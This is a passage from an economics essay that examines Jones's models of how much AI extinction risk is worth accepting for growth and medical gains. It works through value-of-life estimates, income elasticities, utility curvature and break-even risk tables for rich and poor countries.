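With near-logarithmic utility, the break-even risk depends heavily on the value of life even if AI halves mortality. With halved mortality, it is 73 percent at a value of 2 and 47 percent at a value of 12, a gap of 26 points, compared with under 8 points when *γ* = 2. The 25 percent floor still applies, but consumption gains keep the break-even risk well above it at all of these values of life.

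The singularity makes little difference when *γ* = 2. At Jones's value of 6, it raises the break-even risk for growth alone from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, even though consumption becomes infinite. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent "would be just as good as a singularity". This holds approximately when *γ* is 2 or 3, but not when it is 1.01, where the singularity raises the break-even risk from 35 to 93 percent.

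At that extreme, the value of life again makes little difference. With a curvature of 1.01 and a singularity, the break-even risk for growth alone is 97 percent if the value of life is 2 and 88 percent if it is 12. At a curvature of 1 or below, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking, whatever the value of life. Jones finds this result unappealing and prefers a curvature above 1.

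When *γ* is above 1, wealth can improve a year of life only up to a ceiling, and the room left under that ceiling depends on *v*, the value of a life-year. If *γ* = 2, infinite wealth can improve a year of life by half when *v* is 2, but only by a twelfth when *v* is 12. If *γ* = 3, the possible improvement is half as large, so at Jones's value of *v* = 6, the ceiling is 6.5.

There may not be such a fixed ceiling. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) tried to infer how much American lives have improved by looking at what people pay for safety. The VSL is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Growth in lifetime utility can therefore be calculated from growth in the VSL and the rate at which the utility of an extra dollar has fallen, which they estimate from interest rates. Their baseline estimate is that lifetime utility has risen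 more than fivefold since 1940, whereas applying a fixed utility curve to consumption growth gives only about a doubling.

Trammell and Jones suggest one explanation: new and better goods raise the limit on how well off money can make someone. Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836, but he could not buy a treatment that nobody had invented. However, the estimate is sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe.

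If they are right about new goods, Jones's earlier model undervalues growth, and the value of life matters less than in the growth-only columns. Suppose that AI's inventions immediately doubled the utility of a year of life, with no change in mortality and with life without AI as in Jones's model. For *γ* = 2, the break-even risk would be 38 percent at a value of 2, 46 percent at 6 and 48 percent at 12. At a value of 6, a singularity that brings infinite amounts of existing goods has a break-even risk of only 7 percent. Multiplying the utility of a year has much the same effect as adding years of life, because both gains are larger when a year is already worth more.

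### A value that nobody chose

Jones fits his utility function to the US value of a life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) weigh growth against extinction with the same family of functions, but they set utility to zero at the level of consumption that barely keeps a person alive. This choice fixes the scale of utility, but it also sets the value of a life-year at a strange level.

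Their model has no medical gains. If the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent under logarithmic utility. It falls to 0.28 percent at a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001 percent at a curvature of 2. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent for a curvature of 1.5, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) They conclude that with curvature above 1, almost no extinction risk is tolerable.

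These results imply that their calculations set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence, as if a person could stay alive on a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption under logarithmic utility, 430 at a curvature of 1.5, and 47,000 at a curvature of 2. With Jones's consumption figure of $40,000, a year of life at a curvature of 1.5 is worth about $17 million, roughly 70 times the usual US figure.

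Using Jones's value of 6 in their set-up, with the same growth and discount rates, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at a curvature of 1.5, and from roughly 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 13 at a curvature of 2.

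## What is a life valued at in the United States, and elsewhere?

The $10 million that Jones uses is now on the low side for the United States. The US Department of Transportation's value has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million, passing $10 million between 2016 and 2017. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and raises the value each year for inflation and growth in real incomes.

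The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a similar value. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, which differs from the other department's by less than 1 percent. It is based on a research review with estimates from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars and a midpoint of $9.0 million. Adjusting for inflation and higher earnings adds about 55 percent, and a little more growth brings the range for 2026 to between $6.6 million and $21.5 million, a more than threefold difference.

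EPA relies on older evidence, 26 studies that it reviewed for a 1997 report to Congress. Based on these, its guidance recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) puts the recent figure at roughly $11.7 million. In 2004 EPA's air office switched to a lower value, $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, based on three newer reviews. The agency later went back to the older figure because no scientific panel had reviewed the lower one.

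EPA applies the same value to everyone in the United States, whatever their age or income. The health department does, however, raise the value over time as incomes grow. It assumes an income elasticity of 1 and real earnings growth of about 1.1 percent a year, which brings the central value to $15.6 million by 2035.

The newer figures also affect the value of a life-year. A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years. Kearsley discounts those years at 3 percent, which makes them worth 23.1 years today, and divides $14.1 million by 23.1 to get $611,000 for one year of life. That is about 11 times the $56,000 of yearly consumption in Jones's 2025 paper, close to the 12 in the earlier tables. Without discounting, a year of life is worth $346,000, or 6.2 times yearly consumption. Jones's value of 6 therefore still fits the current US figures without discounting, but it is too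 low by almost half with 3 percent discounting.

### Danger pay and survey answers

Of EPA's 26 studies, 21 look at wages. Economists collect data on pay and fatal accidents in different jobs, then use statistics to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of schooling, experience and other factors. If workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year earn $1,400 more than similar workers in safer jobs, their VSL is $14 million. Other studies do the same with purchases, such as airbags and bicycle helmets.

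The method assumes that workers know the risks they are taking, which they may not. People who mind danger less are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so the extra pay may understate what everyone else would want. Surveys avoid the second problem by questioning a cross-section of people, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and their answers can be inconsistent. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* found that the choice between behaviour and surveys made no significant difference to the results.

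With either method, the amount economists observe is about one ten-thousandth of the VSL, and multiplying it up for large risks can overstate what people would pay. In *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, a World Bank study, Chang, Stevens and colleagues estimated how much of a year's income people would give up to live that year at the lowest death rates achieved anywhere. With a fixed VSL, the estimate was 35 percent of world income. It fell to 23 percent when they assumed logarithmic utility and let each further cut in risk be worth less than the one before. For some groups with very high death rates, the fixed VSL implied that people would pay 16 times their annual income, which they could not do.

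### Deaths without a dollar figure

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths it expects to prevent by reducing two of the main air pollutants it regulates, ozone and fine particles small enough to get deep into the lungs (PM2.5). EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will keep estimating emissions in tons until it is confident enough in its models to assign dollar values again.

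The agency argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. The uncertainties it lists include how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and how to value each death. It particularly criticises its old shortcut of assigning an average dollar benefit to every ton of pollution, since a ton released near a city does more harm than a ton released in a desert.

The agency still reports costs in dollars. It estimates that the turbine rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate. It reports the effect on nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, only in tons, with a yearly change ranging from an increase of 88 tons to a decrease of 296.

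Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, which the agency did for decades with the approval of scientific panels. They add that the costs are also uncertain, and that the agency devotes six lines to that uncertainty. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team that estimated these benefits. The sums can be large. When the agency tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

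A dollar total that leaves out deaths is the same as one that values them at zero. Officials may still consider those deaths when they make decisions, and an agency statement in The Republic said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact". But a growth-risk model that left out deaths would count only the consumption gains from AI, so its optimal choice would be to go ahead at any level of risk.

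Federal agencies still use the VSL. EPA's guidance page, updated later the same month, still recommends $7.4 million for any analysis that values averted deaths, and the transport and health departments both put higher values into effect in March. But other federal guidance has changed. The White House budget office updated its instructions for cost-benefit analysis in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the update in early 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Agencies now use the 2003 version again. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's (Federal Register, 2026).

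### Carrying the value abroad

Most countries have few studies of their own or none, so analysts usually borrow a value from a country that has them and adjust it for income. Economists call this benefit transfer. Starting from the United States, the formula is

VSL abroad = US VSL × (income abroad / US income)^*ε*,

where *ε* is the income elasticity. In a country with a quarter of US income, an elasticity of 1 makes the VSL a quarter of the US figure, or about $3.6 million if the US figure is $14.2 million. With an elasticity of 0.5 it is half the US figure, $7.1 million, and with 1.5 it is an eighth, $1.8 million.

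Dividing both sides by income gives the VSL as a multiple of income:

multiple abroad = US multiple × (income abroad / US income)^(*ε* − 1).

If the elasticity is 1, the exponent is zero and the multiple is the same in every country. If the elasticity is below 1, poorer people's lives are worth more years of their income than Americans' lives are, and if it is above 1, they are worth fewer. This multiple matters more to growth-risk models than the dollar figure because it changes with *k*, the ratio in the break-even formula.

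### Why the elasticity differs between studies

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collects 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 studies of wages in 14 countries. It finds an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in the other countries.

They then calculated values for 189 countries, starting from a US figure of $9.6 million, adjusted for publication bias. The average VSL was $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income ones, $420,000 in lower-middle-income ones and $107,000 in low-income ones. Individual countries ranged from $45,000 to $18.3 million, a 400-fold difference.

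The elasticity probably differs in part because spending on safety competes with spending on necessities. Someone who lives on $1,500 a year and needs $1,000 of it for food and shelter has $500 left over. If their income doubles, they have $2,000 left over, so they could spend four times as much on safety. Someone on $50,000 with the same basic needs would have only about twice as much left over after their income doubled. Wage studies in rich countries mostly compare people like the second person. Viscusi and Masterman's results fit this explanation because the elasticity rose as income fell, and differences in income accounted for much of the gap between the United States and elsewhere.

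Measurement may also contribute. A worker's annual pay reflects overtime, bonuses and bad luck, while decisions about safety are more likely to depend on expected long-run earnings. This mismatch makes income look less important than it is. Large gaps in average income between countries, by contrast, last for decades. But richer countries also have better hospitals and longer life expectancy, and a simple comparison between countries attributes the effects of these advantages to income.

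Jones's utility function predicts the same pattern, though not the same numbers. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gives the elasticity that follows from such a function as

*ε* = *γ* + 1/*v*,

where *γ* is curvature and *v* is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. Poorer people have a lower *v*, so the second term is larger for them. With logarithmic utility, the elasticity is 1.17 at the US value of 6 and 1.5 at a value of 2, which is roughly what Adhami and colleagues calculated for Ethiopia.

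With a curvature of 2, the elasticity in the United States would be 2.17, which is about twice the highest estimates from the wage studies or more. Lashkari infers a curvature of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 from elasticities of 0.5 to 1. That is below the logarithmic case, a curvature of 1, so utility would have no ceiling. This counts against Jones's preference for a curvature above 1, but it doesn't settle the matter. His models depend on how people's valuation of life changes as a whole society gets richer over decades, and the OECD warns that economists know less about that than about differences between countries.

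The same curve doesn't work for poor countries. With *γ* at 2 and *v* at 6, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to the US. At a seventh of US consumption, this formula makes life worth nothing, and below that, worse than being dead. That isn't credible for the billions of people who live on less, so values for poor countries have to come from another source.

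### What the guidance recommends

Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) recommend that analysts of health and development projects in poorer countries use good local studies where these exist. Otherwise, they recommend trying three values: 160 times national income per person, 100 times national income per person, and the US value adjusted for income with an elasticity of 1.5. The multiple of 160 comes from a US VSL of $9.4 million and income of $57,900 per person. In a country with an income of $2,000 per person, the three values are $320,000, $200,000 and about $59,000.

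The value of a life also has a floor of 20 times income. Kearsley calculates that a 40-year-old American's remaining years have a present value of about 23 years, so a figure much below 20 times income would value someone's life at less than their expected future income. With an elasticity of 1.5 and a US income of $57,900, the floor applies only in countries with incomes below about $900.

Chang and colleagues follow this guidance closely, with an elasticity of 1.2 for countries poorer than the United States and 0.8 for richer ones. For the country with an income of $2,000, their method gives a value of about $163,000 per life, or 82 times income. Both they and the 2019 guidance measure income at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries and so narrows the gap with the United States compared with market exchange rates.

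The OECD's 2025 meta-analysis is the largest collection of evidence, with more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its recommended values draw on about 2,400 of those estimates, all from 2009 or later. The simple average across all countries was $5.5 million, but this mainly reflects where the studies were done. Adjusted to the world's average income, the global value is $2.7 million, a natural choice for anyone who wants to use one figure for every life.

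OECD values a life in the United States at $8.5 million at 2022 incomes, about two thirds of the $12.5 million that the Department of Transportation used for that year. Its value for the European Union is almost the same, $8.4 million, despite the EU's much lower income. The values also depend a good deal on method. OECD's 2012 recommendation for its member countries, updated for inflation and growth, would be $4.6 million, while its new one is $7.1 million.

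To get a value for a single country, the OECD starts from the average for the smallest group the country belongs to and scales it with an elasticity of 1. It advises analysts to check their results with an elasticity of 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poor ones. Using these elasticities lowers the value for Luxembourg from $19.2 million to $12.1 million and for Tanzania from about $240,000 to $127,000.

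Using separate averages for groups of countries makes the VSL jump at the income cutoff between them. A country with an income of $13,485 per person would have a VSL of $1.7 million if it counts as high-income and $1.1 million if it doesn't. The OECD suggests averaging the two.

The OECD's default is a separate value of a life for each country, even for policies that affect several countries. The OECD allows a single value in some cases, such as common EU rules, where each country typically has one vote.

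### How little of this comes from poor countries

None of the 14 countries in Viscusi and Masterman's wage data is low-income, so their $107,000 for low-income countries is entirely an extrapolation. Researchers can run surveys in places that lack reliable records of wages and accidents. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used 937 survey estimates from 76 studies in 23 countries. To learn more about lower incomes, Masterman and Viscusi added 208 estimates from nine studies in low- and middle-income countries, but these studies covered only four new countries.

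The OECD's collection includes many studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but most come from Europe and North America. To have enough evidence for an average, the OECD had to put all low- and middle-income countries into one group, which ranges from the poorest countries in the world to those with incomes of $14,000 per person.

The final table applies the transfer formula to the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million and the US output per person of $86,000 in Jones's 2025 paper. The other incomes are the World Bank's cutoffs between country income groups. The number in brackets is the VSL as a multiple of income.

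| Country | Income per person | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | $14.2 million (165) | $14.2 million (165) | $14.2 million (165) |
| On the line between middle and high income | $14,005 | $5.7 million (409) | $2.3 million (165) | $930,000 (67) |
| In the middle of the middle-income range | $4,515 | $3.3 million (721) | $750,000 (165) | $170,000 (38) |
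| At the top of the low-income range | $1,145 | $1.6 million (1,431) | $189,000 (165) | $22,000 (19) |

For the low-income country, the highest value is 75 times the lowest. One way to judge these values, which the OECD also suggests, is to compare what people would have to pay with what they earn. An American with an income of $86,000 would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, or 1.7 percent of a year's income. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone with an income of $1,145 would pay $164 for the same reduction, or 14 percent of their income, which seems implausible for someone that poor. With an elasticity of 1, they would pay $19, which is the same share of income as the American would pay.

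With an elasticity of 1.5, they would pay about $2. They could at least afford that, but it values their life at 19 times their income, just under the minimum in the 2019 guidance.

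## Does scaling the value to income change the answer?

If the income elasticity is 1, scaling the value of a life to income changes the dollar figures but not the break-even risk. The break-even risk of catastrophe is *ℓ* + *B*/*k*, where *ℓ* is the medical gain, *B* is the consumption gain and *k* is the value of a life divided by consumption. Because the value of a life changes in proportion to consumption, *k* is the same in every country, about 180 on Jones's figures. Two countries that get the same medical gain and the same percentage growth from AI therefore have the same break-even risk.

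If the elasticity is not 1, *k* changes with income in the same way as the ratio of the VSL to income. Both are higher in poor countries than in the United States if the elasticity is below 1, and lower if it is above 1.

(These comparisons treat consumption as the same share of income everywhere, which is only roughly true. Jones and Klenow, in *Beyond GDP?*, a comparison of living standards across countries, put the share at 66 percent in China, 90 percent in the United States and 92 percent in Malawi, using surveys from the mid-2000s. If the VSL were the same multiple of income in all three, *k* would be about a third higher in China than in the other two.)

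### A country with a twentieth of US consumption

Suppose the average person in a country consumes $2,800 a year, a twentieth of the $56,000 in Jones's 2025 paper. Suppose also that AI would bring each person extra consumption worth 20 times their current annual consumption, or $56,000, and medical advances worth a third of their remaining life, which is equivalent to Jones's halving of the death rate.

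| Income elasticity | Value of a life | *k* | Break-even risk | Break-even risk without the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.2 million | 805 | 26% | 2% |
| 1 | $500,000 | 180 | 31% | 10% |
| 1.5 | $112,000 | 40 | 45% | 33% |

In the middle row, the odds are 1/3 + 20/180, or 0.44, which is a risk of 31 percent. An American who gained the same third of a life and 20 years of consumption would have the same break-even risk, though their 20 years of consumption would be worth $1.1 million.

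With an elasticity of 0.5, medicine accounts for nearly all of the result, since it alone would justify a 25 percent risk. With an elasticity of 1.5, the consumption gain adds more to the odds than medicine does (0.50 compared with 0.33). So the rule that the value of a life hardly matters once AI extends lives holds less well in poor countries if the elasticity is high.

The top row is the hardest to believe because it implies that people would pay $224, or 8 percent of a year's consumption, to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, compared with $50 and $11 in the other rows. Survey evidence also points to an elasticity above 0.5 for poor countries. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates it at about 0.55 in affluent countries but 1.0 in poorer ones. If the elasticity in a poor country is between 1 and 1.5, scaling the value to income either leaves the break-even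 risk at the American level or raises it.

### US lives with local consumption

An analyst could easily combine the US value of a life with a poor country's consumption, perhaps because using one value for every life seems fairer. In this example, *k* would be $10 million divided by $2,800, or about 3,600. The consumption gain would then add only 20/3,600, or 0.006, to the odds. The break-even risk would be about half a percent without the medicine and 25 percent with it, which is almost exactly what it would be with the medicine alone. The analyst would conclude that growth is worth almost nothing to people who live on $2,800 a year.

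Nobody in that country values safety at this rate, which would mean being willing to pay $1,000, more than a third of a year's consumption, to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk.

The same error can arise in calculations for the whole world. According to Jones and Klenow, the average person in their 152 countries had 23 percent of US income in 2007. Valuing everyone's life at $10 million therefore makes the world's *k* about 780. If AI would bring everyone the same medical gains and 20 years' worth of their present consumption, the break-even risk is 26 percent. Without the medical gains, it is 2.5 percent. Scaling the value of life to income with an elasticity of 1 raises these figures to 31 percent and 10 percent.

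A uniform value of $2.3 million, 23 percent of the US figure, also gives 31 and 10 percent. Using a single value for every life causes no distortion here, as long as it matches the average consumption of the people it covers.

The opposite mismatch makes growth look too valuable. If an analyst divides the OECD's global value of $2.7 million by US consumption of $56,000, *k* falls to 48. For an American who gains 20 years of consumption, the break-even risk then rises from 10 to 29 percent without the medicine and from 31 to 43 percent with it, even though Americans' willingness to take risks has not changed.

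Combining one country's value of life with another's consumption can distort comparisons of living standards as well as AI models. Jones and Klenow compare living standards in the United States and Malawi, counting life expectancy, leisure and inequality as well as consumption. They find that US living standards are 106 times Malawi's if they value Malawi's shorter lives as Malawians would, but 796 times if they use the American value of a year of life.

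### From elasticity to curvature

So far, the size of the consumption gain has been an assumption. In Jones's models it depends on curvature, which is linked to the income elasticity. Changing the elasticity can therefore change the answer even for Americans, whose *k* stays at 180.

Lashkari's formula for that link takes only a few steps to derive. The dollar value of a year of life is *u*(*c*)/*u*′(*c*), the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more dollar. When consumption rises by 1 percent, two things happen:

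- The year gets better. Its utility rises by 1/*v* percent, where *v* is the value of a life-year in years of consumption.
- The extra dollar becomes less useful. Its utility falls by *γ* percent, which is the definition of curvature.

Both changes raise the dollar value of the year, so the income elasticity is

*ε* = *γ* + 1/*v*.

At the US value of *v* = 6, the 1/*v* term is only 0.17. With an elasticity of 1, five sixths of the difference in what slightly richer and slightly poorer people pay for safety comes from how much a dollar is worth to them, and one sixth from how good their lives are. Courard-Hauri and Lauer similarly argue in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously* that differences in the VSL reflect how much people value extra money rather than how much they value their own lives.

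The next table shows the results of Jones's richer model for a range of elasticities, converted into curvatures with the formula. It keeps *v* at 6, growth at 10 percent and his other numbers. The rows for curvatures of 1.01, 2 and 3 are his, and the others are calculated with the same equation.

| Income elasticity | Implied *γ* | Break-even risk, growth only | Break-even risk, growth and halved mortality |
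|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | any risk |
| 1 | 0.83 | 80.0% | any risk |
| 1.18 | 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14.3% | 37.3% |
| 1.7 | 1.53 | 9.7% | 33.2% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3.17 | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

"Any risk" means any risk short of certain extinction. Utility has no ceiling in those cases, and 10 percent growth forever raises it faster than discounting shrinks it, so the future with AI has infinite value. This is an extreme case because it depends on growth never slowing, but if the elasticities from wage studies measure curvature, the acceptable risk in Jones's model should still be far higher than he concludes.

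An elasticity of exactly 1 at every income requires the utility function 6*c*^(1/6), in which each doubling of consumption makes a year of life about 12 percent better. A year of life is then worth six years of consumption, however rich people become. In Jones's simple model, with an annual extinction risk of 1 percent and growth of 10 percent, each extra year of AI improves life by about 1.7 percent and cuts the chance of survival by 1 percent. It is therefore always worth running the AI for one more year, so the total risk of extinction approaches 100 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, AI is never worth running.

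Anyone who takes an elasticity of 1 from the wage studies therefore has to decide whether to use it only to adjust the VSL between countries or also as evidence about the shape of utility. The first use does not change the result, but the second raises the break-even risk for growth alone from 4.9 to 80 percent.

### Reasons to keep a higher curvature

Economists also estimate curvature without looking at the value of life, and many of their results are higher. Jones (2013) reviews some of this evidence in *Life and Growth*, a paper on how safety concerns should affect economic growth. Research on asset prices and on how much people work supports a curvature above 1, and values above 1.5 are common. Evidence on how readily people shift their spending between years is more mixed. The traditional finding is that they do so reluctantly, which implies high curvature, but two of the studies Jones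 cites imply a curvature below 1.

The value of life has also risen faster over time than comparisons between people would suggest. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, estimated the US value of a life at ten-year intervals over that period and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per person.

*Life and Growth* cites Costa and Kahn's study and another as showing that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which would fit a curvature of around 2. Costa and Kahn's own range is lower and, with *v* at 6, implies a curvature of 1.3 to 1.5. The table then gives a break-even risk of 10 to 14 percent for growth alone, which is two to three times the figure for a curvature of 2 but well below the logarithmic one. Their estimate comes from one country during a period when fatal accident rates fell faster than ever before,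 so it may not hold for other times and places.

Health spending is another argument for high curvature. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, people should spend a growing share of their income on living longer as they get richer. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that this explains much of the rise in US health spending. In their model, which uses standard economic assumptions about preferences, health spending rises considerably faster than income.

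All 16 OECD countries with data for both 1971 and 2010 increased the share of GDP they spent on health, according to Jones. Health's share of US research and development spending also rose, from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. But these trends could have other causes. Better medicine gives people more to buy, for example, and Jones acknowledges that health research may simply be following health spending. He also mentions a study of US counties in which hospital spending rose by a smaller percentage than income, although the income changes there were local and temporary.

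Reading curvature directly off the wage and survey studies is also a problem because they find a higher elasticity in poor countries than in rich ones. Jones's family of utility functions, fitted to a US value of 6, can produce this pattern only if curvature is above 0.83. Below that, poorer people have a higher *v*, so 1/*v* is smaller for them and their elasticity is lower than richer people's. No single curve of this kind fits both the survey estimate of 0.55 for affluent countries and the estimate of 1.0 for poor ones. A curvature of 0.38 would match the first but would predict an elasticity below 0.55 in poor countries.

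The low estimates from rich countries may therefore partly reflect how researchers measure income, or the functions may have the wrong shape. Either problem would weaken Lashkari's case for a curvature below 1 without establishing that it is 2. The evidence over time supports a value above 1, where utility has a ceiling, but that ceiling may be higher than Jones assumes. Unlimited wealth could improve a year of American life by a third with a curvature of 1.5, compared with a sixth with a curvature of 2.

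### Would poorer people accept more risk?

Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, to be more willing to gamble on AI because extra consumption improves their lives more. Living standards in the least developed countries also have much further to rise, since the standard of living in the United States is around 50 times theirs. In an interview with SIEPR, Jones suggested that large improvements in living standards could make poorer nations more tolerant of AI's risks.

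Whether this is right depends on what AI brings them. Suppose it gives everyone $56,000 and no medical advances. For an American, that is one year's consumption and justifies a risk of about 0.6 percent. For someone who consumes $2,800 a year, it justifies a risk of 2, 10 or 33 percent, depending on the elasticity. The poorer person accepts more risk in every case because, at any positive elasticity, the dollar value of a life is lower for people with lower incomes.

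If AI instead raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, the poorer person accepts more risk than the American only when the elasticity is above 1. At 1, both accept the same risk. With an elasticity of 0.5, the poorer person accepts less. A gain of 20 years' consumption then justifies a 2 percent risk for them and a 10 percent risk for the American.

Jones's utility functions all give the value of life an income elasticity above 1, so in his models poorer people always accept more risk for the same percentage growth. With logarithmic utility, *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to the United States. At a twentieth of US consumption, a year of life is worth 3 years of consumption instead of 6. With near-logarithmic utility, the break-even risk for growth alone is about 49 percent for people at that level, compared with 35 percent for Americans.

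Poverty can have the same effect across generations. *Life and Growth* includes what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model, in which each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption, but it has a small probability of killing the generation that does it. It is worthwhile as long as that probability is below the growth rate divided by *v*. When curvature is 1 or more, *v* rises with consumption, so poor generations do the research until one is rich enough to stop.

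Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in a model where society can spend money to reduce the risks of technology. They describe safety as a luxury, because it makes sense for society to adopt risky technologies early, while consumption is low and extra consumption is more valuable, and to pay for safety later. In their model the same society goes through both stages, but rich and poor countries would face an AI catastrophe at the same time and could not each choose their own level of risk.

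### Where the US curve breaks down

With a curvature of 2, poorer people's tolerance for risk rises so steeply that the model stops making sense. If US consumption counts as 1, Jones's curve puts the value of a year of life at

*v* = 7*c* − 1.

Only the top row of the table, which uses US consumption of $40,000, comes from Jones's 2023 paper. The other rows apply his richer model to people who consume less.

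| Consumption per year | *v* | Break-even risk, growth only | Break-even risk, growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| $10,000 | 0.75 | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| $5,700 | 0 | 40.0% | 56.9% |
| $2,000 | −0.65 | any risk | any risk |

The value of a year reaches zero at a seventh of US consumption, or $5,700. The break-even risk at $5,700 is still only 40 percent because the model includes 2 percent growth without AI, which makes later years worth living. At $2,000, the whole future without AI is worth less than zero even with that growth, so certain extinction scores higher in the model than leaving things as they are.

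The formula already gives doubtful values at higher levels of consumption. For someone who consumes $10,000 a year, it values a year of life at only $7,500. As Jones notes, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, people would presumably give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it, so *v* should not be below 1. With a curvature of 2, *v* falls below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year.

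A great many people live on less than $5,700 a year, or 14.3 percent of US consumption. Jones and Klenow put average income in 2007 at 4.4 percent of the US level in sub-Saharan Africa and 14.1 percent in coastal Asia. Incomes in Asia have grown a great deal since then, but many people in each region have less than the average.

The threshold depends on the curvature, the level of consumption and the US value of a life-year. A curvature of 1.5 lowers it to $2,500, and a curvature of 3 raises it to about $11,100. With the $56,000 of consumption from Jones's 2025 paper and the same $250,000 for a life-year, a curvature of 2 gives a threshold of about $10,200. Using the health department's $611,000 for a life-year instead would lower that threshold to about $4,700.

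In a footnote to *Life and Growth*, Jones says the threshold is "very low for plausible parameter values" and can be ignored. But in the paper's numerical example, a year of life is worth 3.5 years of consumption, average consumption is $36,000 and curvature is about 2.7. These values imply a threshold of about $11,500. Ignoring it does little harm when modeling the average American, but a model of everyone alive needs to include it.

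None of this is evidence that poor people's lives are not worth living. *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* (2019) points out that when researchers assume a utility function to weigh income against years of life, the function sets the income below which a life counts as not worth living. Jones fitted his curve at one point, the average American's consumption, so its value at a seventh of that consumption is an extrapolation.

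### Repairing the curve

One fix is to give each country its own utility ceiling, *ū*, chosen to match a local value of life. For a country with a twentieth of US consumption and a *v* of 3, the break-even risks with a curvature of 2 are 8.7 percent for growth alone and 32.2 percent with halved mortality. These are the earlier results for a *v* of 3, which used the same method.

The difficulty comes when the country gets richer, as it is expected to do with AI. If its people now consume $2,000 a year, their *v* reaches the present American value of 6 when they consume only $3,500. At $40,000, their *v* is 79 and a year of life is worth more than $3 million, while Americans with the same consumption value a year at about $240,000. Separate constants can describe each country today, but they imply that people with equal consumption would value their lives very differently.

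Jones and Klenow had the same problem. With a curvature above 1, their model implied that a person would rather be dead than live in a country as poor as Malawi. To fix this, they added a constant to everyone's consumption before calculating utility. The constant was 5 percent of average US consumption with a curvature of 1.5, and 20 percent with a curvature of 2. They chose round numbers just large enough to make expected lifetime utility positive in every country.

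The same repair works in Jones's AI model. If $8,000 is added to everyone's consumption and *v* is still 6 for Americans, a person who consumes $2,000 has a *v* of 1.25. In a single gamble on unlimited wealth, with no growth otherwise, that person's break-even risk would still be very high, at 80 percent, compared with 17 percent for an American. The 80 percent depends heavily on the added $8,000, which nobody has measured. It is four times what this person actually consumes, and its purpose was to keep utility above zero.

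Logarithmic utility avoids the problem without an extra constant. Jones and Klenow use it in their main calculations and find positive utility at every age in all the countries with detailed survey data. In Jones's AI model, logarithmic utility reaches zero only when consumption falls to about $100 a year. At a twentieth of US consumption, it gives a *v* of 3, the value the country-specific constant was chosen to match.

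But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it also brings back the high tolerance for risk that led Jones to prefer a curvature above 1. For the country with a *v* of 3, the break-even risk for growth alone is 49 percent with near-logarithmic utility and 9 percent with a curvature of 2 and a local constant, even though the value of a life is the same in both calculations. When mortality is also halved, the figures are 68 and 32 percent.

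## What do equity weights change?

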